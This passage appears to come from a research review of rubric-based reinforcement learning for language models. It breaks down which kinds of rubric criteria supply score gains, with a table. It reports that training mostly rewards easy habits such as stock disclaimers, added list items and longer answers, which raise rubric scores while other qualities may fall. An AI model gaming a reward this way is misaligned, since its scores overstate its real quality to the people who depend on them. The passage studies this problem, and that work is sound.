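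Lv and colleagues also tested whether better wording could replace their graph. They wrote the conditions into the text of the criteria and added up the scores as usual. Averaged over both language models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, about half of the improvement from GEAR, which reached 73.3 with the original wording. These benchmarks mostly measure how well an answer satisfies a rubric, so the answers could still have gotten worse in ways the rubrics don't cover.

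### Which criteria supply the gain

The breakdown by Mahmoud and colleagues lets us calculate how much each kind of criterion contributed to the total gain in the medical run with the strong judge. Each contribution is that kind's share of the weight multiplied by its rise in satisfaction.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Rise in satisfaction (points) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
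| A specific statement | 49.4% | 12.5 | 45% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 18.1 | 24% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 34.9 | 22% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 23.4 | 6% |
| Clear style or formatting | 11.3% | 5.7 | 5% |
| True claims, or the absence of something | 8.6% | −2.0 | −1% |

Essentially all of the gain came from criteria that ask an answer to include something. Among these, criteria that were easier to satisfy contributed more relative to their weight. Disclaimers, which a stock sentence can satisfy, had a share of the gain more than twice their share of the weight, while the share from specific statements was slightly less than their share of the weight. Style criteria also seem easy to satisfy, but their scores rose little, perhaps because the untrained model already met more than half of them.

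Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, observed a similar division in other rubrics, where the scores for some qualities systematically fell as the total score rose. They propose comparing answers separately on each quality, so that a large lead on one cannot hide a loss on another.

Optimization favors a group of easy criteria whose scores rise together, because one habit, such as writing longer answers with more items and disclaimers, satisfies many of them at once. Generic criteria also recur across prompts, so training keeps reinforcing the habit. This kind of domination differs from the single big jump because yes/no criteria have no heavy tails. Clipping extreme scores cannot prevent it, since no individual score is extreme.
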